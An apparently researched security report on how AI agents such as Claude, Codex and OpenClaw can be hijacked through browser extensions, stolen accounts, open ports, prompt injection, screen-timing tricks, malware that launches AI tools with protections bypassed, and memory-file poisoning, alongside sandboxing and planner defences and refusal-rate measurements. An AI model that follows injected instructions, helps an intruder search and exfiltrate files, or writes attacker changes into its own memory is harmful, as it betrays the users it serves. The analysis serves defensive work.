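Dispatch connects devices, so the browser and the agent don't have to be on the same machine. Weizman describes an employee who signs in to her personal Claude account on her work laptop. A malicious extension on her home computer could then run commands on the laptop, even if her company controls every extension on its own machines. He tested the attack on a single computer, so the two-computer case is a prediction, but it follows from what Dispatch is designed to do.

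Forever Security has seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch on its customers' work computers, but doesn't say how many. Anthropic offered Dispatch only on individual plans, so a company would normally encounter it through accounts that its administrators don't manage and may not know about.

By the same reasoning, Pentera's attack might be made shorter. If a signed-in session on claude.ai is enough to use Dispatch, someone who has stolen the account could sign in from his own browser and send commands without poisoning the preferences, looking for Desktop Commander or inventing an error. Pentera finished its work before Dispatch existed, and nobody appears to have demonstrated this version, but a stolen Claude account may be considerably more dangerous for people with Dispatch than Pentera's report suggests.

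### Is Dispatch still there?

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Five days later Anthropic accepted the report as valid, then closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found internally. The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, with a target date of the end of October.

The target date passed, and people could still use Dispatch in early November. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* describes it as a limited beta closed to new users, while existing users "can keep using it for now". In August it was open to Pro and Max subscribers in general. Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November don't mention a retirement. Weizman wrote on 4 November that the flaw was still exploitable, nearly six months after his firm had reported it. The Hacker News reports no real attacks.

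Closing Dispatch to new users stops the number of exposed people from growing but doesn't protect those already exposed, who can turn the feature off themselves. Anthropic advises users not to turn on Dispatch until they know how to disconnect it quickly, but the help page doesn't explain how.

Anthropic accepted this report after rejecting Pentera's, although in both attacks someone with access to the user's signed-in account gives Claude instructions that lead to commands on her computer. This is possibly because Anthropic built Dispatch for the phone app and never meant it to be reached through claude.ai, whereas it did mean preferences to sync. If so, the company is judging whether its design worked as planned, which is a fair test for a bug but doesn't help a user whose computer is running an attacker's commands.

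Weizman thinks retiring Dispatch won't solve the problem, because Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions also let a website direct an agent on the computer. He says extensions can carry out the same attack through them, but he hadn't published a test when he made the claim. Remote Control has at least one extra protection. Since June, administrators on Team and Enterprise plans have been able to require members to verify a device before using it to control a local Claude Code session. That should stop someone with a stolen account who signs in from their own computer. It seems less likely to stop an extension in a browser on a device the user has already verified, and it isn't available for personal accounts.

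### Fake clicks in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that can read pages and act on sites where the user is signed in. Browsers normally isolate extensions from each other, so that one with few permissions can't use another's. In 2026, researchers found two ways around this isolation, both using a script running on claude.ai.

LayerX reported the first, which it calls ClaudeBleed, on 27 April. Claude for Chrome accepted messages from claude.ai without checking who had written the script that sent them, so any extension that could put a script on the site could send Claude commands. LayerX used this to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider and to copy source code from a private GitHub repository. It also had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to someone else and delete the sent message.

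The researchers also targeted Claude's safeguards against some of this. They altered buttons and hid warnings on web pages so that risky actions looked safe to Claude, and found that repeated approval requests could weaken its confirmation checks, according to Shrivastava in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*. Anthropic added checks in version 1.0.70 but left the outside access open.

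By the time another firm, Manifold Security, examined the extension, claude.ai could no longer send it arbitrary prompts. It could only start one of nine fixed tasks, after a click on a particular button. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the extension didn't check whether a person had made the click. Browsers mark each click with a value called isTrusted, which is true if a person clicked and false if a script did. A script could create the button, choose one of the nine tasks and click the button, and Claude for Chrome would start the task. Manifold demonstrated this with six lines of code that it pasted into the browser's developer console on claude.ai.

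The nine tasks include reading the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026). The fake click starts a task, but by default Claude still asks the user before it proceeds, though she may see only a normal Claude window with a brief permission request. If she has turned on "Act without asking", Claude reads her email silently. Manifold's severity scores are 7.7 with the default settings and 9.6 with automatic execution, according to TechRadar.

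The list of nine tasks is an improvement because an attacker can no longer tell Claude to email him a document. But the list only limits what a script can request and doesn't establish that the user requested it. Checking isTrusted would stop Manifold's six-line script, but it might not stop an extension that invisibly places the button over something the user is about to click anyway. The click would then be genuine, but the user wouldn't know what it had started.

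Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and later closed the report as resolved, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026). But Manifold found the code unchanged in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and the flaw was still unpatched a week later.

How much an attacker gains from these flaws depends on their extension's permissions. An extension that can run on every site can already read Gmail whenever the user has it open, so using Claude saves it some work but gives it little new access. An extension limited to claude.ai gains far more, because it couldn't otherwise see the user's mail. ThisBash gives an attacker more than either flaw, because ordinary site permissions would never let an extension run commands on the computer.

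### Agents that listen for connections

Some agents accept tasks over a network so that the owner can write to them from a phone or connect them to other programs. The agent's program listens for these tasks on a port, a numbered channel through which a computer receives connections. The usual precaution is to accept only connections from the same computer.

If the owner opens the port to the internet, anyone can try to connect. An attacker doesn't need to know who she is, because automated scanners constantly search the internet for open ports. If the agent also requires no password or key, the attacker can give it tasks as if he were its owner and use whatever she has given it access to.

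An attacker who reaches OpenClaw through a stolen account, a browser extension or the network could do a great deal. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as an agent that acts without waiting for a prompt and is most useful with complete access to its owner's digital life. It can manage the owner's inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web and write in chat apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. Owners configure OpenClaw themselves, so their exposure depends partly on settings that many may not understand.

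A web page may still reach the agent's program when the port is closed to the outside, because a script on the page runs in the owner's browser and can try to contact ports on the same computer. The program then receives a connection from its own machine. Browsers generally prevent a page from reading another site's replies, but a command can do damage even if the page can't read the reply. Browsers also leave more of the checking to the receiving program when a page uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages. The browser reports which site the page came from, and the program has to check this and refuse connections from sites it doesn't recognize.

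An agent that trusts every local connection would therefore accept commands from any web page its owner visits. Requiring a long random key prevents this because the page can't guess it, but a page may be able to guess a short password if the program allows unlimited attempts.

Claude's Chrome extension once had a similar flaw. The security firm Koi found that the extension accepted prompts from any page whose address ended in claude.ai. Anthropic had let an outside company, Arkose Labs, host its CAPTCHA puzzles at one such address, a-cdn.claude.ai. A bug in the CAPTCHA code let an attacker run a script there, and the extension passed the script's prompts to Claude. Koi called the attack ShadowPrompt.

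The victim only had to have the extension and visit the attacker's page. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* reports that she didn't need to click anything or approve a prompt, and that Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.41. ClaudeBleed and the fake click, which came later, both require another extension in the victim's browser, and getting one installed is much harder than getting someone to open a web page.

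## If malware is already on the computer, does the agent make things worse?

The agent often makes little difference, because malware that runs with the user's rights can already read most of her files and use her accounts. An agent matters more when it has something the malware lacks, such as a permission the operating system gave only to the agent, or a link to a second computer. It can also do searching that an intruder would otherwise have to do by hand. In August 2025, malware tried to use AI tools this way on programmers' machines.

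### A burglar who opens the window from inside

Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, set out the traditional argument on Microsoft's developer blog in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2006). A bug that lets someone run code they choose is serious, he writes, but it is only a security hole if it lets them do something they normally couldn't. For example, if a program breaks when its user types a very long file name, she could, with enough effort, craft a name that makes the program run her own code. Chen lists seven steps for doing this, then gives the easy way, which is to write the code and run it. He compares such an attacker to a burglar who gets in by unlocking the windows from the inside.

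Chen returned to the subject in an essay with the same title (2023). A finder had told Microsoft that a Windows component could run any command, but the attack started with the victim double-clicking a malicious program. Microsoft asked the finder, "what can the attacker do that they couldn't do without this issue?" The finder didn't know. Chen answered that the attacker gained nothing, because his program was already running and could do the damage itself. The same question works for estimating the risk an agent adds.

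Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, follows the same rule. Its *Chrome Security FAQ* says that code running under the user's account can replace programs, change settings, read any data the account owns and email it to the attacker. No application can defend itself against that. If a company strengthened its agent against other programs on the machine, malware could replace the agent with a doctored copy. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* puts local attacks first in a series on common reports that don't earn a reward.

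The rule's defenders acknowledge exceptions. Chen says that injecting code does matter if the target program runs at a different security level, as some Windows services do. Chromium may accept a report if one of Chrome's components lets someone gain extra rights on the computer. Microsoft also lists the Windows security boundaries whose flaws it intends to fix, including those between one user and another, between a sandboxed program and the rest of the system, and between a device and the network. An agent that runs with the user's ordinary rights is on the same side of these boundaries as the malware.

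Some researchers use a much wider definition of a crossed boundary. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from T_q, the smallest set of actions that would fulfil the user's request q. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action τ for which

τ ∉ T_q

By this definition, malware achieves an escalation when it gets an agent to open one unnecessary file, even if the malware could have opened the file itself. The definition is useful for designing an agent that should do only what its user asked, but it doesn't measure how much worse off the user is, which is what Chen's question addresses.

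### Clicking on a screen that has changed

Xu's timing attacks are a good test of the traditional argument, because they achieve very high success rates and start with code already running in the user's session. They exploit the delay between the agent's screenshot and its click. Xu measured this delay for Claude Opus 4.6 in 10 tasks on a virtual Ubuntu computer and found an average of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A person who saw a window appear over a button would probably stop, but the agent clicks where the button was when it took the screenshot.

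In each attack, the malware changed the screen one second after the screenshot. The table gives the share of 45 trials in which the malware redirected the click.

| What the malware put in the way | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covering the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A small hidden window, raised over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| An invisible layer over a web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

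Some versions of the attack never worked against Claude. The agent never clicked a fake notification in the corner of the screen, because it was aiming elsewhere. It never clicked a fake warning in the middle either, though the warning usually stopped it from finishing its task. The hidden window also couldn't cover the icons in Ubuntu's dock, which the system always draws on top.

These results are less alarming than they look because the attacker gained so little. In the second attack, the click landed on the attacker's own window. The window was labeled as confirming a transfer of $9,999, but it wasn't connected to a bank. The click only made the attacker's program record that it had received a click, and the program could have written that record by itself.

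The third attack did affect something outside the attacker's own window, since it sent an order form to the attacker's address instead of the shop's. But code that can put an invisible layer over a page can already change the page in other ways. A human customer would have clicked on the layer too, because it looked exactly like the page underneath. The agent's delay therefore helped this attacker very little.

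A more worrying version would place a genuine button where the agent is about to click, such as one that approves a payment in another program. On the Linux display system that Xu used, malware would hardly need this trick, because programs in the same session can generally send clicks to each other's windows. On a Mac, a program needs the user's permission to control other applications. An agent that works through the screen has that permission, so the trick could let malware that lacks it trigger clicks in other programs. Xu describes 50 scenarios, 10 of them about gaining higher privileges, but reports results for only six tasks, none of which tests this version of the attack.

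Xu's proposed defence is to check the screen again just before each click. The agent's program takes a new screenshot and cancels the click if any of three comparisons looks wrong:

- The first examines a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target. It cancels the click if a similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, falls below 0.92. Harmless changes never pushed the score below 0.97, while the hidden window brought it down to 0.54 on average.
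- The second cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere on the screen have changed noticeably.
- The third looks for new windows with words such as "security" or "warning" in their titles.

The check takes less than a tenth of a second. With Claude, it stopped all 135 attacks that used a notification, a warning or a full-screen window, and all 45 that used the hidden window. The invisible layer changes no pixels, so the check cancelled only one of those 45 clicks, and that was because the browser happened to flicker. Xu suggests adding a check of the page's underlying code.

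The defence might be annoying on a real desktop because it could cancel harmless clicks. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the 0.2% threshold is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. A genuine chat notification is larger, and a playing video would change far more pixels. Xu set the threshold on a quiet Ubuntu desktop and saw no false alarms in 30 harmless trials. Even if the check wrongly cancelled one click in 20, there would be about a 21% chance of seeing no false alarms in 30 trials.

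Xu also did not test malware that waits for the check to finish. Such malware would have only a few tens of milliseconds before the click, but Xu says a window can appear in tens of milliseconds. Malware with the user's permissions might also be able to turn the check off, though Xu's threat model excludes this possibility.

### Permissions that other programs don't have

macOS asks the user to approve individual programs before they can record the screen, control other applications or open certain personal folders. So it is no longer quite true, as the traditional argument assumes, that any program running as the user can do whatever she can. Malware that she has never approved may be unable to read some of her documents, but if her agent has permission, the malware can try to get the agent to read them.

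Ji and colleagues describe an older version of this confused deputy problem on Android phones, where each app has its own permissions. An app that isn't allowed to know the phone's location can get it through the system's settings app, which has permission. An agent could be a more useful deputy because it accepts requests in ordinary language and can do many different jobs, while a settings app has a fixed set of functions.

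Malware may not be able to use the agent's permission so easily, though. When one program starts another on a Mac, the system may treat the first as responsible for what the second does, so an agent started by the malware could face the same restrictions as the malware. The malware would then have to influence the agent that the user starts herself, perhaps by planting an instructions file like the AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, and get past any approval prompts she has left on.

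Windows has a similar protection called Controlled Folder Access, which guards chosen folders against programs that may be malicious. Microsoft classes it as an extra layer of defence, not a boundary, and doesn't by default issue security updates for ways around it. Microsoft treats User Account Control, the dialog that asks before system-wide changes, the same way. If malware changed a protected folder through an approved agent, it would be doing something it couldn't do before. That would meet Chen's test for a security hole, but Microsoft still might not fix it.

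### Signed-in accounts and linked devices

Even without an agent, malware can often use the websites where the user is signed in. Browsers store cookies, small pieces of data that keep people signed in, and malware commonly steals them. The Chromium project doesn't claim to protect cookies from code running with the user's permissions. It suggests that people who worry about this let the browser store fewer cookies and passwords.

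The agent's connectors may give the attacker a little more access. If the key to the user's Slack account is on the agent maker's servers, malware can't copy it from her laptop, but it can have the agent search her messages. The attacker gains nothing from this if the user is also signed in to Slack in her browser.

The agent adds much more risk when it links devices. Weizman predicted, but did not test, that a malicious browser extension on a user's home computer could send tasks to her work laptop through Dispatch. Other malware on the home computer could presumably do the same. If this attack works, it crosses a boundary that Microsoft does defend, because the attacker previously had no way to run anything on the laptop.

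One device could already affect another before agents existed. Chrome, for example, copies a user's extensions to her other devices, and Chromium's FAQ includes the question of whether this is a vulnerability. A copied extension normally stays inside the browser, but a task sent through Dispatch can lead to commands running on the computer itself.

### What the Nx malware got from AI tools

In late August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) puts its downloads at about 4 million a week. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* reports that the attackers had exploited a flaw in the project's automated jobs on GitHub to steal a token for publishing on npm.

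Installing one of these versions ran a hidden script. On Linux and macOS, the script looked for login tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then put what it found in a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) describes the attack this way and does not mention AI.

The script also checked for command-line AI tools, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it prompted the tool to search the disk for sensitive files. JFrog reports that the script started the tools with a setting that bypasses their built-in protections. StepSecurity calls this the first known case of malware using developers' AI assistants against them.

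The AI tools probably contributed only a small part of what the attackers stole. According to GitGuardian's *the nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025), 33% of the compromised systems had at least one such tool, so the script had none to use on the other two-thirds. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* found that the prompts were "not very effective" and that the AI parts often didn't work. The same request can produce different behaviour each time, which makes these tools harder for a malware author to rely on.

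A second wave of damage didn't need an agent either. By the evening of 28 August, someone was using stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, which anyone can do from their own computer if they have a token with the necessary rights. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) counted more than 190 affected users and organisations and more than 3,000 repositories.

The attackers still had a reason to try the AI tools. An ordinary malicious script looks only in the places its author thought of, so it may miss a wallet with an unusual name in an unusual folder that a person might find in a few minutes. An agent can read the folder names and decide where to look next. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) calls the use of these problem-solving abilities a "foreboding escalation". Deepwatch, a security firm, expects malware that uses AI to try other methods when something blocks it,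 as human intruders do.

This is plausible, but Nx is poor evidence for it because the AI parts failed so often. It is also limited evidence of what the same script would do today. Newer models should be better at finding files, but also at recognising that they shouldn't hand them over, and it is hard to know which improvement would matter more.

Nx also shows a limit of Chen's question, which covers what an attacker can do but not how much work it takes. The script could have opened nearly every file that the agents could. But an attacker who has infected thousands of computers can't look through all of them himself. If an agent on each machine does this for him, he may steal much more without gaining any new access rights. He could instead pay for his own language model and have the malware send it lists of files, but using the victim's agent saves him that expense, and he doesn't need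 an account that the AI company could trace or close.

Later malware has combined the two methods again. The npm campaign of February 2026 stole passwords directly and also tried to make the user's agent collect keys through a fake MCP server. The unauthorised Cline update of the same month installed OpenClaw on machines that may not have had an agent. A newly installed agent lacks the permissions and accounts that a user gives her own, but malware can still install one on a computer that has none.

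### Activity that looks normal

Security software often looks for programs that behave unusually. An agent reads many files, runs commands and sends data to its maker's servers as part of its normal work, so a theft through the agent may attract less attention than the same theft by an unknown program. An attacker can also send commands through an agent so that they blend in with its usual traffic.

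The Nx attackers made little use of this advantage, since they posted the stolen data in public repositories whose names contained "s1ngularity-repository". A security team could also watch for an AI tool starting with its protections off immediately after a package installation.

In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that made the AgentHijack patches, show a subtler way for malware to hide. The malware controls the agent's own program, perhaps because the user connected it to a malicious tool server. This program takes the screenshots for the model and carries out its clicks, so the malware can change what the model sees.

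The researchers built a dashboard like the ones security analysts use, with one button to acknowledge an alert and another, for administrators, to reset credentials. The compromised program swapped the pictures of the two buttons in the screenshot. The model chose what looked like the acknowledge button, but the click opened the window for resetting credentials. Swapping the pictures takes eight lines of code, plus about 30 to find the buttons.

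Liu and colleagues call this privilege escalation, but the dashboard accepted the click, so the agent's session must already have been able to open that window. A program that controls the mouse could have clicked the administrator's button without involving the model. The swap mainly gives the attacker a cover story, because to anyone who reads the log later, it will look as if the agent tried to acknowledge an alert and clicked in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which 56.7% of agents' actions missed their target, so such a mistake would hardly stand out. That figure comes from older models, and the cover story will become less convincing as agents become more accurate.

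One proposed defence is a separate program that examines every click before it happens. A picture check compares the image around the click with examples of permitted and forbidden buttons, and a text check compares the model's written reasoning with examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions. The two checks catch different things. In 20 scenarios with plain grey buttons such as "Send", the text check caught all of the dangerous clicks and the picture check caught none.

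On 260 real screenshots from professional software, the best combination caught 87.4% of simulated wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of correct ones. Blocking one correct click in nine would be a serious nuisance, since only about 30% of ten-click tasks would finish without an interruption if the errors were independent. The program also does not check what the agent types, and it misses harm that comes from a series of individually harmless clicks.

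A checker only helps if the malware can't interfere with it. If it relied on the agent's screenshot, it would get the swapped buttons, so it has to read the real screen. If it runs under the same user account as the malware, Chromium's argument applies to it too, because the malware can change it or turn it off. Running the agent under a separate account from the checker would put a real boundary between them.

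### A person at the keyboard

Someone who finds the computer unlocked can open and copy the user's files, much as malware can, so Chromium's rule applies to them too. Chromium advises locking the screen, encrypting the disk and giving each person who shares the computer a separate account.

He could also ask the agent to search the user's files and email. If he has only five minutes, it may find more than he would by himself. He could leave instructions in the agent's settings that keep working after he has gone, as Pentera's researchers did from a stolen account, although installing malware would work just as well.

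The agent might refuse to help the attacker. In *Alignment Is Local*, An, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how three models respond to a person who has no special access and only talks to the agent. They used 43 harmful tasks based on phone screenshots, such as reading out someone's private documents or turning off a security setting. The person either made the request in a single message or worked towards it over four. In some tests, the agent had a short instruction to refuse risky requests.

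| Model | One message, no safety instruction | One message, with it | Four messages, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 14.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 37.2% | 58.1% |

The percentages refer to replies that advanced the harmful goal. No agent carried anything out, and agents on a desktop might behave differently. Still, a person willing to keep talking has a good chance of getting help from any of the three.

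An and colleagues attribute the increase over four messages to the accumulating conversation, but part of it may come from the person having four chances to succeed. If each message to Claude had an independent 23.8% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 66% of the time, which is more than the 44.2% they found. The comparison is rough because the early messages may be deliberately mild, but the results don't show that earlier messages make later ones more likely to succeed.

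On an unlocked computer, a refusal gives the user little protection because the intruder can do most of these things by hand. Refusals matter more when someone can reach the agent but not everything it controls, as on a public kiosk or a shared device. Ji and colleagues give the example of a smart home in which guests may leave messages but only the owner may open the front door, while the agent can do both. They combined the owner's request to read her messages with a guest's order to open the door, and found that the attack was still feasible against a model trained to resist injected instructions. When the attack works, the guest gets a door opened that he could not have opened without the agent.

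## How do sandboxes, permissions and approval prompts change what an attacker needs?

Sandboxes, permissions and approval prompts mostly add to what an attacker needs after fooling the model, rather than making the model harder to fool. The added requirement might be a valuable file the agent is allowed to open, a permitted way to send it out, or a user who approves the action. Some of these requirements are much harder to meet than others. After Perplexity barred Comet's agent from file:// addresses, for instance, no wording in an invitation could make it open one. An approval prompt, by contrast, stops an attack only if the user says no.

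Goel (2026) notes in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that a sandbox limits the damage from prompt injection but can't prevent it by itself. An attacker also doesn't need to break out of the sandbox if what he wants is already inside. In one test, Goel left login secrets in the environment settings of an agent running on GPT-5.1, and the agent behaved unsafely in all 10 runs. He studied agents hosted in the cloud, but this test matters for personal computers too.

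### A separate Windows account for the agent

According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, any program that an agent starts on Windows normally inherits the permissions of the user's account. In October 2025 Microsoft announced agent workspace, which instead gives each agent its own account. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes this as a standard account, which has no administrator rights. The agent works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop while the user keeps working in theirs. Microsoft's Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in applications, began using the workspace in November 2025, when Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced it for Windows Insiders, who test early versions.

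According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the agent has limited access to the user's profile folder but can get permission to read and write in six folders inside it: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the feature gave the agent access to all six. Later builds first ask the user, who can choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. The agent can also open any folder that every account on the computer can open, and use any application installed for all users.

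An attacker who hijacks this agent gets the contents of the six folders if the user has shared them, which for many people include tax returns, contracts and family photos. He doesn't automatically get browser cookies or the hidden folders where programmers usually keep login keys, because those are elsewhere in the user's profile. To reach them, he would need a flaw in Windows, or the user would have to run something the agent had left in a shared folder.

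The workspace would also have limited the calendar attack on Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop extensions run with the user's permissions, whereas MCP connectors registered with Windows run inside the workspace by default. An attacker who got such a connector to run commands would control the agent's account, which is still harmful but much less so than controlling the user's. The separate desktop should also help against Xu's timing attacks, because malware in the user's session would first need a way to put a window on the agent's desktop.

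Microsoft's agentic AI feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* interprets this warning as advice that only people who understand the risks should enable the feature.

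The setting, which is off by default, is meant to confine the agents that use it and contains no AI itself. Leaving it off keeps Copilot Actions from working in this way, but does not confine another company's agent that the user has installed and runs under her own account.

### What Windows offered by late 2026

Microsoft's support page for agent workspace, last updated in December 2025, describes an experimental preview. The company has since built a broader system on the same idea, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview in June, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported in October that MXC was generally available on Windows 11.

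With MXC, a developer or IT department writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations an agent may use, and the operating system enforces it. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the site's code but only read the live server's settings. If it tries to change the settings as a shortcut, the operating system should block the change.

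The agent can't alter this policy, which is an improvement on the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined. In OpenClaw and the three similar agents, the rules about which files the agent may open run at the same privilege level as the part that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes control of that part can get past the rules without crossing another boundary.

Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes several kinds of MXC container. The lightest confines a single process and suits code that a model has just written. A session container has its own account, desktop and clipboard, so it is the closest to agent workspace and the most relevant to an agent that clicks and types. Others run Linux tools, and an experimental kind uses hardware virtualisation for the riskiest work.

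When an agent runs in a well-configured container, an attacker can steal a file only if the policy lets the agent read the file and contact a place where the attacker can collect it. Even a strict network policy may allow that contact. In PromptFiction, Claude's sandbox could reach little beyond Anthropic's own service, but the attacker had an account there that he could use to collect the file.

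The policy may also allow too much. An agent that can't open a file it needs will get stuck, so MXC offers a "permissive" mode that records forbidden actions but doesn't block them. This helps developers work out what the agent needs, but a product left in that mode would gain little protection from its policy.

OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Nvidia's OpenShell already worked with MXC at its release, and Anthropic was among the companies expected to follow, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026). A compatible agent may still run outside a container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes an arrangement in which the agent stays in the user's session and only its tool calls and code can run inside containers. The controls that would let companies manage these policies centrally and distinguish an agent's activity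 from an employee's were still to come in October.

### What Claude and Codex confine

Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own restrictions, which depend on how the agent acts. The table is based on their documentation, and the Codex defaults in the first row date from March 2026.

| How the agent acts | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code and commands | Cowork uses a sandbox on Anthropic's servers; Claude Code normally asks before running a command | No network access, and a sandbox that typically confines the agent to its working folder |
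| Controls the screen | No sandbox between Claude and the user's applications | On a Mac, two system permissions, then the user's approval for each application |
| Works without asking each time | In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI system checks commands | Auto-review handles requests that would otherwise wait for a person |

Cowork restricts commands most strictly, because it runs them on a different computer. A malicious command can't reach the user's documents unless Claude first fetches them through the desktop app. Codex runs commands on the same computer as the user's files, but under the documented defaults an attacker would need the user to have allowed network access or to approve it when asked.

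Neither sandbox does much to restrict what the agent clicks in programs where the user is already signed in. There, the attacker needs the agent to have permission to use an application that can do something the attacker wants. OpenAI's requirement that the user approve each application helps, since an agent that may only use a spreadsheet can't click "Send" in an email, but it helps much less once the user has approved a browser.

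Extensions can bypass these sandboxes entirely, as Desktop Commander did in the calendar attack. An agent's actual behavior may also differ from its documented defaults, as Forever Security's tests of Codex in the Downloads folder suggest.

### A planner that never sees the screen

All these defences still let the model read an attacker's text and then choose the next action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) split these two tasks between two models. The first, the planner, writes a complete plan from the user's request before the second model sees the screen. The second model looks at the screen and answers questions in the plan, such as where a button is. An ordinary program carries out the plan, and nothing the second model reports can add a step to it.

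The planner must anticipate what the screen might show, which makes the plans very long. If a website may or may not open with a cookie notice, the plan needs instructions for both cases. Before acting, it gets a description of the screen, uses a model to compare that with a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and chooses a branch based on whether they match. On average, the plans have 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses.

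Foerster and colleagues assume a fairly strong attacker who can put content into parts of what the agent sees, such as advertisements, forum posts and his own websites. He also knows the user's task and the agent's tools, and can roughly predict the plan, but he can't read or change the planner. The design prevents this attacker from using the usual form of prompt injection. For example, text on a web page can't make the agent upload a folder if the plan doesn't include uploading one.

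The agent completes fewer tasks with the defence. Foerster and colleagues measured this on OSWorld, a test with 369 tasks in applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. The table covers the automatically scored tasks that each agent could do without the defence, and shows how many it could still do with it.

| Model that reads the screen | Tasks done without the defence | Still done with one plan | Still done by at least one of five plans |
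|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

Foerster and colleagues emphasise the last column and say the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure assumes someone can try five plans and pick the one that works. This is easy on a test machine, but on a real computer a failed plan may already have sent an email or deleted a file. With a single plan, Claude kept only 28% of its performance. Even that may overstate how much the design preserves, because the undefended Claude was limited to 15 steps and completed 37.7% of OSWorld, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

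The claim that the defence improves a small model by 19% also depends on extra attempts. UI-TARS rose from 24.4% of all tasks to 29.0%, but the higher figure allows three plans per task. With one plan, and counting the same 30 tasks that OSWorld marks as successes by default, the figure is

(51 + 30) / 369 = 22.0%

which is slightly worse than having no defence.

These results may improve as models do. The three screen-reading models performed almost equally well on the same 60 tasks, with 65% to 68% solved by at least one of five plans, so the quality of the planner seems to matter most. The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as the undefended agent, which is tolerable. A variant that calls the planner after every step used 29.6 times as many.

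An attacker can still deceive the model that reads the screen, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the model identifies it as a real one, and the agent follows its plan and clicks on it, which opens the attacker's website. The attack worked, and two methods of cross-checking the model's reading of the screen did not reliably stop it. But the attacker can only choose among actions already in the plan. One deception at a routine step may be enough to send the agent to the wrong page, but redirecting a bank transfer would require a plan that includes a transfer, and probably several consistent deceptions.

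The design also can't help when the steps of a request are in the untrusted material. When the user in the calendar attack told Claude to "take care of" her events, Claude had to read them to find out what to do. A planner that couldn't see the calendar would have been safe from the attacker's event but unable to do what she asked.

The planner also has to trust the user, so instructions that arrive in her name, through a prompt sent by a link, a stolen account or a malicious extension, would presumably go straight to it. The design greatly limits an attacker who can only publish content, but does much less against one who already has a foothold.

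### One success can outlast the session

Many agents keep settings, standing instructions and notes about the user in ordinary files, and update some of them as they work. An attacker who hijacks such an agent once may be able to make it change those files, so that later sessions start with the attacker's changes. The changes remain even if the user closes the conversation and deletes the malicious email.

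Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), a different team from the two led by other Chens above, tested whether Linux can prevent this in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*. The researchers assume that the attacker can only place content where the agent will read it, and that the hijacking succeeds. They ran 55 attacks on a simplified version of OpenClaw. In 35 of them, planted content led the model to make a lasting change to its own files. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly, using the agent's permissions.

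A sandbox has trouble here because the agent is supposed to write to these files. Let a be a change the attacker wants and ℓ a legitimate change, and let π(x) be what a defence can see of a change x, such as the account, the file and the kind of operation. The problem arises when

π(a) = π(ℓ)

"Remember that the user prefers short answers" and "remember to copy the user's files to this address" may each appear to the operating system only as a line that the agent added to its memory file. Any rule based only on that information must allow both changes or block both.

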